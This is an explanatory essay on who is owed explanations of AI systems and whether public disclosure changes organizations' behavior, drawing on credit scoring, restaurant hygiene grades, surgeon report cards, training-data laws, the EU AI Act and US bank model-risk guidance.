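# Who is owed an explanation of an AI system, and whether public disclosure changes behavior

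## Four audiences and what each needs to know

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why it gives the results it does, fitted to a particular person's question. Banks, employers, hospitals and governments use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a course of treatment, and lawmakers increasingly require them to account for the results. AI developers also publish a good deal about their products, some of it by choice. Few people who write rules for AI oppose openness. *Think about the stakeholders first!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2023) cites a review of more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines and similar non-binding rules, 87% of which mention transparency. There is much less agreement on who needs to know what, and on whether publishing it changes an organization's behavior.

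### One refused loan

A hypothetical American lender scores car loan applications with a machine-learning model, a program trained on past loans to predict who will repay. The model uses an applicant's income, debts, time in the current job, recent credit applications and several hundred other facts to calculate a score. The lender normally refuses anyone who scores below 620. One applicant scores 584. A loan officer could overrule the score but lets it stand, and the lender sends the applicant a refusal.

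A loan applicant wants to know why she was refused and what would change the decision. A true reason may not help her get a loan. Bell and colleagues give the example of someone refused because of age, which the person can't change. But that reason might still give an applicant grounds to contest the refusal, since American credit law forbids discrimination by age.

The loan officer has to decide whether to trust this particular score. He may have information the model lacks, such as a new contract that the applicant's employer has just confirmed. In its own loan example, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests showing the officer past applicants who resembled this one and got the same result. That would do little for the applicant, who wants to be told a few things she could change.

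A regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to demand information, investigate and impose consequences, needs to know whether a model breaks the law across all applicants. A single refusal is almost worthless as evidence of that. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises American lenders, described this kind of review in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). Its examiners found that credit card lenders' models produced worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. They then built alternative models, most of which appeared able to narrow the gaps while predicting about as well.

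What a regulator needs to know depends on the law it enforces, and the law on equal credit has since changed. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (Cooley, 2026) reports that a CFPB rule in force since July 21, 2026 removes the "effects test" from the regulation on equal credit. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could still be unlawful because of its unequal results. Without it, the legal question depends more on a model's inputs and the lender's reasons for choosing them, and less on the gap in outcomes. The rule is still in dispute. Two organizations represented by the National Consumer Law Center sued over it in October, according to the center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

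The public, most of whom will never apply to this lender, need to judge whether lenders should use such a model at all. That depends on how often the model is wrong, whom its mistakes harm, and whether a simpler model or a human being would do nearly as well. Even a flawless letter to every refused applicant would not answer these questions. Few members of the public will study the evidence themselves, so they rely on intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, campaign groups, lawyers and rating bodies to read disclosures for them.

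### Explanation, disclosure and the words around them

Researchers and lawmakers use the terms in this field loosely. Bell and colleagues found no consensus among technologists on what "transparency", "explainability" or "interpretability" mean. Lawmakers and engineers also often use different words for the same thing, such as "redress" in law and "recourse" in engineering.

Documentation is an organization's record of how it built, tested and runs a system. The lender's file on its training data is documentation even if no outsider ever opens it. Disclosure is information that an organization gives to an outsider, by choice or by law, about a system or the organization's own conduct. The file becomes a disclosure when the lender sends it to the CFPB. An explanation answers someone's question about why the system gives the results it does. The refusal letter is both a disclosure and an explanation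 if it states the real reasons. Sending the applicant the model's source code would be a disclosure but not an explanation, because she couldn't tell from it why she was refused.

Bell and colleagues define transparency as "the degree to which a human can understand an AI system", so it depends on the reader as well as the publisher. Others use the word for openness about a whole system and keep "explainability" for the reasoning behind its results. Chen (2024) does this in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, which reports a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore. The broader definition has the advantage of separating publication from understanding. David Heald, a scholar of public sector accounting, made that separation before AI was the issue. He called transparency nominal when an organization is open about its documents, and effective only when someone outside can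 process them. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) applies his distinction to AI systems in public life.

Oversight means watching how a system works in practice, with the power to step in. The loan officer oversees individual scores, and the CFPB oversees the lender. Accountability is an organization's duty to answer for a system to someone who can impose consequences. The lender is accountable to the CFPB, but hardly at all to a newspaper reader who dislikes what it does. Disclosure can support both without producing either. An enabling disclosure lets someone with the power to act do something they otherwise could not. A performative disclosure gives the appearance of accountability but leaves no one better able to act.

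Much of what organizations disclose about AI comes in four standard forms. A model card is a short structured document describing a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report that a frontier lab (a company developing the most capable general-purpose models) publishes with a model, covering the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. An algorithm register is a public list in which a government describes the algorithms or AI systems it uses. A transparency report is a company's public account of its own practices, usually published periodically or with a product release. Social media companies' transparency reports already serve varied readers, including campaigners, advertisers and social scientists, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). None of the four forms would include any information about the refused applicant's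 own application.

### One result, a whole model, an organization

Arya and colleagues call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction, as in "Your score was 584 mainly because you have been in your job for four months." A global explanation describes the behavior of the entire model, as in "Across all applicants, recent requests for credit count for more than income." Neither kind can replace the other, because a factor that led to one applicant's refusal may hardly matter overall, and a lender can have a plausible reason for each refusal while refusing one group far more often than another. Bell and colleagues expect policymakers and compliance officers to care mostly about the whole system, and operators and affected people to care mostly about individual cases, though an auditor may well want both.

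Some of the applicant's questions are about the lender, and the model can't answer them, such as who set the cutoff at 620, who checked the training data, and who will look at her case again if she asks. The lender could show exactly how the model turned her file into a score of 584 without mentioning that its managers raised the cutoff last month. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes this distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*, part of the guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Outcome-based explanations clarify a specific decision, and process-based explanations show that an organization governed the system properly while designing and using it. The public mostly needs process-based explanations to judge the lender's use of the model.

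### Fitting the account to the audience

The idea that different people need different accounts of an algorithm predates the guidance. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight types of transparency according to who receives it and for what purpose. The recipients include a developer looking for faults, a user who wants to challenge a credit decision, and an expert, perhaps a regulator, reconstructing the crash of a self-driving car. Arya and colleagues at IBM turned a similar list into software that matches explanation methods to the person asking.

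The ICO and the Turing Institute sorted explanations into six types by content, for organizations that have to answer people's questions. The last column of the table below applies these types to the invented loan.

| Type | What it covers | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in accessible language | Her four months in the job and her recent requests for credit lowered the score |
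| Responsibility | Who develops and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review | How to reach the review team, and how long a review takes |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | The debts in her credit file, including one she has already paid off |
| Fairness | Steps taken against bias, and whether this person had equal treatment | Whether similar applicants of another ethnicity got the same result |
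| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | How often the model misjudges applicants |
| Impact | Effects on the individual and on wider society | What a refusal would mean for her, ideally before she applies |

An organization doesn't have to give everyone all six types of explanation. The ICO's *Task 1* advises putting rationale and responsibility first and choosing the rest by sector and by what is at stake. A company that filters job applications should add a fairness explanation, because past hiring may have biased the data. A hospital whose radiologists use AI to look for cancer should add safety and performance, because the system may fail on images unlike those in its training data. The ICO also tells organizations to consider their audience, and lists staff who use a system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors or external reviewers. The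 general public is not on that list, although impact explanations touch on effects on society.

Bell and colleagues argue that engineers tend to invent an explanation method and then look for someone it might help. They propose identifying the stakeholders first, then each one's goal, then the question an explanation must answer, and choosing the method last. The six goals they list are validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, and recourse.

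Their example is a system at Portugal's national employment agency, which Bell had worked on. It rates unemployed people as at low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more, and job counselors use the rating when they assign help such as retraining. The counselors saw the main factors behind each rating, and policy officials received an audit of the whole algorithm for bias. The developers had not considered the unemployed people themselves, though someone with a low-risk rating might have good reason to appeal it, since a higher one could bring better help. Even though the counselors were an intended audience, the explanations made them more confident in their decisions while somewhat lowering the quality of those decisions.

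### The danger of convenient stories

Bell and colleagues' approach largely lets the people who build the system choose the audiences and what each one hears. A lender could use that freedom to tell the applicant that her short time in the job was the problem, the loan officer that the model is highly accurate, the regulator that ethnicity is not among the inputs, and the public that the model is fairer than the staff it replaced. Each statement might be defensible on its own, but nobody would get a full account of the system.

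Weller recognized early that an explanation given to a user can benefit the company instead. In two of his eight types of explanation, the company wants the user to stay comfortable or to buy something. He cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the line at a library copying machine. Of the people they asked, 60% let them in when they gave no reason, 94% when they said they were in a rush, and 93% when they gave the empty reason that they had "to make copies". A refusal letter with empty reasons might calm applicants about as well as an honest one.

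A company can also choose among true explanations to suit itself. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates cooperative settings, such as a company helping doctors to use its diagnostic tool, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing a customer who may sue. It considers explanations that a second program produces after a complex model has reached its result. On a standard credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual, each a set of changes that would have reversed the decision. All of these explanations are true, and nothing in the mathematics marks one as the real reason, so the bank can give whichever it prefers and the customer cannot show that it is false.

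The best reply is that the accounts must be checkable against one another. Suppose the letter gives the applicant's four months in her job as the reason for refusal. An examiner with access to the model can rerun her file with four years instead of four months and see whether the score rises. If it does not, the letter is wrong. CFPB examiners found car lenders using models with, in some cases, more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had never validated that their method of choosing reasons for refusal letters produced accurate reasons, and the CFPB told them to test and validate it.

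Bordt and colleagues would answer that an examiner who can query the model does not need the lender's explanations and should test the decisions directly. That seems right for the examiner. But the applicant cannot query the model and has only the letter, so its accuracy still matters. Checking its accuracy, however, cannot stop a lender from choosing which true reasons to give. If the lender had to fix its rule for choosing reasons in advance and apply it to every applicant, it could not tailor the choice to a customer who looked likely to complain, although it might still favor a rule that left out awkward reasons.

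The same kind of check works on published figures. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, large online platforms publish transparency reports with totals and file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes adding up the individual records and comparing the sums with the reported totals. Examining both sources can reveal problems that one alone would hide. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), X's transparency reports had only slight faults, but almost all of the roughly 218,000 decisions it had filed in the database concerned synthetic media. X recorded practically all of them as handled without automation on the day the content appeared, which is implausible.

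Researchers could examine X's two accounts because both were public. In the loan case, the applicant has her letter, the loan officer sees the score, and only the lender and its regulator can access the model. Nobody will compare the lender's four accounts unless the regulator does or the law gives an intermediary the access to do so.

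## How a disclosure could change behavior, and when it cannot

Suppose a new law required the car lender to publish a table every January showing how often its model misjudges applicants and which groups it misjudges most. The law's supporters would hope for fairer lending, but the law can directly produce only the table, and much else would have to happen before anyone's loan decision became fairer.

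Legislators often require companies or agencies to disclose standardized information in order to reach a specific goal, such as safer food or less pollution. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) call this targeted transparency in *Targeting Transparency*. The US federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005, according to their count, as reported in The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*.

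### Five premises

Weil and colleagues found that these policies work only by completing a demanding "action cycle", in which people take in the information and respond to it, and the company then responds to them. Split into smaller steps, the cycle gives five premises on which the case for public disclosure rests:

1. The organization makes the disclosure, and it is true.
2. Someone able to act finds it and understands it.
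3. That person acts.
4. The organization notices the action, or expects it, and changes its conduct.
5. The change serves the aim of the rule and is not gaming, which improves the published figures without improving what they are supposed to measure.

In the lender's case, a consumer group might read an accurate table, notice that the model often misjudges people who have just changed jobs, and start a campaign that leads the lender to correct the model. But if the lender instead stopped accepting applications from people in new jobs, the table would look better even though those people would be worse off.

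The chance that all five premises hold is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the premises before it:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five probabilities is 0.7, their product is about 0.17. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.59. The product also can't be higher than the lowest probability. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone able to act will read the lender's table, the law has at most a one in ten chance of working in this way, however honest the lender is.

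These numbers are illustrations, and the premises are not independent. A lender that expects an examiner to read its table will probably fill it in more carefully, so one powerful reader can improve the odds at several steps. Multiplying an average rate of honesty by an average rate of readership would leave out this effect.

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that successful disclosure takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, disclosers and recipients. This claim can be tested against the long record of disclosure outside AI. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analyzed eighteen American and international policies of targeted transparency, a type that includes corporate financial reports, nutrition labels and school report cards.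 They concluded that such policies can improve markets and public debate but are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for.

### Made, and true

Firms do not always disclose their quality voluntarily, although one economic theory implies that they should hardly need to be compelled. In that theory, the best firms disclose to stand out, the next best disclose so as not to look worse than they are, and so on, until silence marks a firm as one of the worst. Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade appearing online.

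A legal duty to disclose makes silence riskier if outsiders can tell when the duty applies, but under New York City's law on automated hiring tools they often cannot. The duty also does not guarantee that a disclosure is true. Advocates of AI transparency often take American nutrition labels as their model, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the government enforces the rules on those labels. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless abandoned random sampling as a way to verify labels. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA secured only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

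Competitors can sue over false claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over a drink that Coca-Cola sold as pomegranate juice. But competitors sue for their own reasons, and federal regulators were investigating POM's own health claims at the time. For most products, shoppers reading the label rely on the manufacturer's word.

### Found and understood

Ben-Shahar and Schneider collected studies of what people do with the disclosures they receive. In one study, about one person in a thousand scrolled through a website's contract terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, long enough to read fewer than 150 words of a text that averaged more than 2,000. A software company once hid a promise in its license agreement to pay $1,000 to any user who responded. Nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

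People who read a disclosure may misunderstand it. American lenders have had to state an annual percentage rate since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. Borrowers became more aware of the rate, but most apparently took it as a percentage of the original loan, when it applies to a balance that shrinks as they repay, so they thought finance charges were about twice as high as they really were. In one study, researchers mailed patients an explanation of how health plans paid their doctors, then phoned each patient to quiz them and repeat the information. Most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

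Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) go too far when they conclude, in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they ignore many situations where compulsory disclosure does seem to work. They do allow that nutrition labels look relatively successful, though they doubt that the labels caused the change in what people buy.

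Their evidence also concerns only one use of disclosure, in which a law requires that standard information be given to a person who has to make a choice. One reader in a thousand is far too few if every customer has to protect herself, but may be enough if that reader is a lawyer or a journalist. So these studies are strong evidence against any AI disclosure that relies on ordinary users to read it, but almost no evidence against a file meant for an examiner.

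### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

A letter grade in a restaurant window avoids most of these problems. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Los Angeles County's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later, and from January 1998 inspectors issued an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. In cities that adopted the county's rule, restaurants had to display the card where customers could see it.

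In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined data on every hygiene inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with individual restaurants' quarterly revenue from tax records and hospital admissions throughout California. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, mostly because of two changes in how inspectors calculated it. Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards raised the average by 4.4 points, or about 5%.

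Diners evidently paid attention to the cards. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene did not affect its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C, so owners had a financial reason to improve hygiene.

But inspectors might just have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. To rule that out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors don't control. They found that these admissions fell 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California and to other digestive disorders. This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, went on to adopt restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates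 that later researchers identified.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, and found almost the same "effect". When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and added a term missing from the original model, the effect disappeared.

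Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title and stood by their result. They wrote that illness fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, and that the lack of a significant difference from the rest of the south might mean the benefits of grading had spread to neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find that implausible, for good reasons. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed benefit appeared there at full strength in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had barely started on the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. The outbreak, by contrast, affected the whole region's food supply. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and it ended after reforms in egg production.

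Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners read the cards and acted on them, and that restaurants scored better as a result. But the evidence that fewer people fell ill is no longer good, and without it, lenient inspectors are again a possible explanation for some of the higher scores.

### Better figures and sicker patients

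Surgeons' report cards in New York and Pennsylvania show that a disclosure can be accurate enough, and people can use it, yet still lead to the wrong response. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Each state adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient knows more about that patient's condition than any analyst with a database. A surgeon worried about a bad rating could therefore decline patients who were sicker than the data showed.

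Studying only the patients who had the operation would miss those whom surgeons turned away, so Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, also followed about 1.77 million elderly patients admitted with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Hospitals have little chance to select these patients because a heart attack is an emergency. For each outcome, the researchers subtracted the change in other states from the change in New York and Pennsylvania over the same period after the report cards.

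Patients who received bypasses in the two states were healthier than before, judging by their hospital care in the year before surgery, which fell by roughly 4 to 5% relative to other states. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such decline. Surgeons performed more bypasses, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. Heart attack patients who had been in the hospital during the previous year did worse than before. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points (the rate among all heart attack patients was 9.4%). They also had more repeat heart attacks and, in one of two versions of the analysis, more deaths.

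The death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. The published figures looked like a success, and several earlier studies reported one. Dranove and colleagues attributed the improvement to a healthier mix of patients. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass because of the report cards.

As supporters had hoped, severely ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals. The data cover no more than the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues caution that report cards might do good over a longer period if they drove weak surgeons out or led others to improve. They suggest reporting on everyone who has the illness instead of everyone who has the operation, so that turning away a sick patient would no longer help a hospital's figures. Similarly, if the car lender has to publish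 how many of its borrowers default, it can improve the number by refusing more people. That would be harder if it had to report on everyone who applied.

### Two shorter routes

Not every disclosure depends on all five premises. An intermediary can find and understand the information on everyone else's behalf. Weil and colleagues mention private organizations that rank schools and environmental groups that rank polluters. A website can also be an intermediary. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco that showed restaurants' hygiene scores to people who were already choosing where to eat. Posting the scores cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to restaurants with higher scores. An alert on the pages of the restaurants with the worst scores cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those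 restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

Weil and colleagues point out that intermediaries' agendas may differ from the interests of the people they claim to represent. Intermediaries also can't do much with a false or empty disclosure unless they have another source to compare it with.

An organization may also change its conduct before anyone reads its disclosure. Some American chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic emissions reduced them before the press and public responded, and Weil and colleagues report similar behavior by agencies that had to disclose contaminants in drinking water. If no reader has to find the disclosure or act on it, only three premises remain. If each has a 0.7 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.34, twice that of the full chain.

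There are two likely reasons for such early changes, and the pollution cases fit both. Managers may have feared the coming reaction, or they may have had to add up their emissions for the first time and disliked the total. The difference matters when designing a rule. Managers will fear a reaction only if they believe someone will read the disclosure, and that fear will fade if nobody reacts year after year. They can learn from the figures even if nobody else reads them, but most of that learning probably happens the first time the organization compiles them.

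### Three gaps in rules on AI training data

Shen and colleagues apply this older research to laws that make AI developers disclose their training data, the material a model learns from. They argue that such laws have three gaps, in specification, enforcement and impact.

The specification gap is the difference between a rule's purpose and what it requires developers to disclose. Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation, which describes a dataset, from access to the data itself. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires only documentation from developers of generative AI. They must post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

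A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. She can't learn this from a statement that some of the data are under copyright, and no current policy requires developers to provide membership access. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the population would need a large random sample or the full dataset. Even then, the auditor might not learn whether the model is biased, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training.

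Some of this vagueness resulted from bargaining. An early version of the California bill called for "a description" of the data. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and unclear definitions, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary", and later allowed developers to give general ranges for the amount of data.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires developers to do and what anyone makes them do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching transparency duties.

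A developer that admits to using copyrighted books or personal records may face lawsuits that cost far more than the California penalty, so it has good reason to keep its disclosure vague. The leading developers have posted statements under the law, in varying detail. Outsiders who can only query the finished model can't verify vague statements.

The impact gap is the gap between a disclosure and any change in conduct. Customers who object to how a developer gathers data may have no alternative, since most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can. A developer can also comply with a disclosure rule by listing thousands of sources in no particular order. Similarly, when US law began to require food companies to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company runs less risk by reporting too much than too little. That leaves fewer foods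 that a person with an allergy can confidently buy.

Two of these gaps correspond to the five premises. The enforcement gap concerns whether disclosures are made and true, and the impact gap concerns nearly everything after that. The specification gap is a useful addition, because a capable reader could closely read a truthful disclosure and still not find the one fact they needed. Shen and colleagues finished their article when AB 2013 had only just come into force, so they predict its impact from other industries and have not measured it.

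### Transparency as appearance

Other critics question what transparency in general can achieve, and Shen and colleagues summarize two of them. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned transparency as an ideal and argued that openness for its own sake may not be an effective way to make algorithms accountable. In 2021 the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute described "transparency-washing", in which large technology companies benefit from publishing information because it gives an illusion of real change.

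Zalnieriute's charge is harder to prove in any given case because it concerns who benefits from the illusion, and a vague law or a hurried employee could just as easily have produced a useless document. Calling a disclosure performative requires proof only that it leaves no one better able to act, whatever the motive behind it.

A performative disclosure can do harm even if no one intends it to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure drives out better regulation, because legislators who have passed a disclosure law can feel they have dealt with the problem. But a weak rule can also be a first step. Weil and colleagues found that some transparency policies grow stronger over time, as groups that use the information press for more of it or companies discover a competitive advantage in disclosing. Others decline into costly routines. Weak early results are therefore a poor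 reason to give up on a new disclosure rule, but if no one has used the disclosures after several years, the rule is unlikely to improve by itself.

### Five tests of an enabling disclosure

Most of the five premises are hard to judge in advance because they concern what people will do. The tests below concern the disclosure and its circumstances, so anyone can apply them on the day it appears. They synthesize the evidence above, but none of the works cited proposes them as a set.

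| Test | What to ask | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient with power | Can someone who receives the disclosure do something about what it reveals? | Diners in Los Angeles could eat elsewhere, but users of AI models may have no alternative |
| Content that fits the recipient's decision | Does it contain the fact this recipient needs, in a form they can use? | A novelist needs a yes or no about her own book |
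| A check outside the discloser's control | Could someone else find out that it is false? | County inspectors graded the restaurants, while food companies write their own labels |
| Timeliness | Does it arrive while the recipient can still act? | The grade hangs in the window, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that patients often choose a treatment before their doctor has informed them |
| A consequence for failure | Does the discloser lose anything by staying silent, misstating the facts or performing badly? | Restaurants with a C lost revenue, but the FDA won only two injunctions over labels in ten years |

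A disclosure can't enable anyone to act unless it reaches someone with the power to do so, has suitable content and comes at the right time. An honest company might publish something useful without an outside check or the threat of a penalty, but nobody could safely rely on its next disclosure. Outside checks and penalties therefore matter most for anything that an organization publishes year after year.

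Passing all five does not guarantee a good result. The surgeons' report cards nearly pass them all. Patients and their referring doctors could choose another surgeon, the death rates were directly relevant to that choice, the states calculated and published them every year, and a bad rating could ruin a surgeon's reputation. Sick patients still ended up worse off. A disclosure can enable people to act and still push the discloser toward the wrong response, so its designer also has to ask what the easiest way to improve the published number would be.

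### Three hard cases

A truthful algorithm register that nobody reads changes nothing, but it could still enable change later. If an entry lists the company that built a city's system for flagging benefit claims for fraud, and the office that can reverse its results, then a lawyer whose client loses a benefit next year can act on information she could not otherwise have found. A register full of vague descriptions would not help her, even if it had thousands of readers. The number of visitors is therefore a poor measure of a register, although years without a single user suggest that the people who could use it don't know it exists or have found nothing they need in it.

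A lender can give its regulator the full model and all its test results in confidence. This filing can pass all five tests even though the public sees none of it, because examiners can rerun the model before more applicants are harmed, order changes and punish false statements. But it depends entirely on one recipient. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies employ few if any AI experts. A regulator can also lose its legal grounds for objecting, as the CFPB largely did when it removed the effects test from its own rules. Nobody else can then step in, and outsiders may not even know there was anything to object to. A public summary of what the regulator examined and ordered would let legislators and journalists oversee the regulator without exposing the lender's model.

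Suppose a company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals writes a model card. While writing it, the engineers realize that they never tested the system on patients over 80, so they run the tests and fix a fault. No outsider ever opens the card. Patients are better off, but the card is not an enabling disclosure, because nobody outside the company gained any ability to act. The benefit came from writing the documentation, and an internal form might have worked just as well. Publishing the card added nothing if the engineers were simply conscientious. But if they took it seriously because they worried that a hospital or a reporter might read it, publication did make a difference, and will continue to only while they believe that such a reader exists.

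## What regulators are owed

Regulators are the readers an organization has most reason to expect. While the refused applicant can ask the car lender why it turned her down, a regulator can ask for the model, its data and its test results, question the people who built it, run its own tests, and punish a false answer. But an examiner who arrives three years after the lender trained its model can't recover tests that nobody recorded, so the law usually requires organizations to keep records as well as letting regulators see them.

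### The file behind a high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, such as to score people for credit, filter job applications or assess claims for benefits. Others are safety parts of products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must write a technical file before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years. Annex IV of the Act requires the file to describe the system's purpose and design, the origin of the training data, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, its foreseeable risks, and later changes. The file must also include test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. An authority reading the file on the car lender's model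 could see whether anyone had tested it for unequal results, and who had signed the test report. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this option to somewhat larger ones.

A high-risk system must also log events automatically while it runs. The provider and the organization using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so if an applicant complains a year later, the logs from her case may be gone.

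Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce these rules. A provider must give them full access to the technical file and the data it used for training and testing. The authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Agencies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get the same information, but under the amendments they must request it through the market surveillance authority.

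The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms. Separate rules cover what frontier labs must file about the models themselves. The office's officials can enter a company's premises, copy its data, and ask any member of staff for an explanation and record the answer. They can ask further questions if they doubt an explanation, unlike a refused applicant, who gets one letter. A company may decline a simple request for information, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the office demands the information by formal decision, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until the company complies.

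For most of the listed uses, including credit and hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to examine the file before the system goes on sale. Only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The file may therefore go unread unless an authority asks for it.

### When the duties apply

The Act originally applied most of its high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union adopted the amendments in July 2026 on the grounds that technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The amending regulation and the amended *Article 113* give these dates:

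| What applies | From |
|---|---|
| Authorities' duty to keep companies' information confidential | August 2, 2025 |
| Authorities' powers to investigate, including the AI Office's inspections | August 2, 2026 |
| Technical files, logs and other high-risk duties, for listed uses such as credit and hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
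| The same duties, for older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The authorities have their powers well before the files they are meant to inspect are required. The rules on which systems count as high-risk have also been postponed, so for now inspectors can act mainly on the Act's bans and labeling rules.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities. The exemption covers every later copy of the same model. For example, a private lender could buy a scoring program in 2029 that needs no technical file, because the developer sold the first copy in November 2027 and has not redesigned it since. This gives developers a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

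### Bank examiners and their models

American bank supervisors have long asked banks to have someone challenge a model before an examiner sees it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance telling banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one so that a person unfamiliar with it could understand how it worked. People who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval were to validate it by checking its assumptions and comparing its predictions with what later happened. Examiners also visit banks, usually every 12 to 18 months, and need no suspicion of wrongdoing to do so.

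The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced the 2011 text. It keeps validation, inventories and "effective challenge" by independent experts, but describes them as sound practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model therefore has to show a legal breach or a danger to the bank to act on it.

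The agencies also withdrew the Comptroller's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's alert *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too novel, but KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about them.

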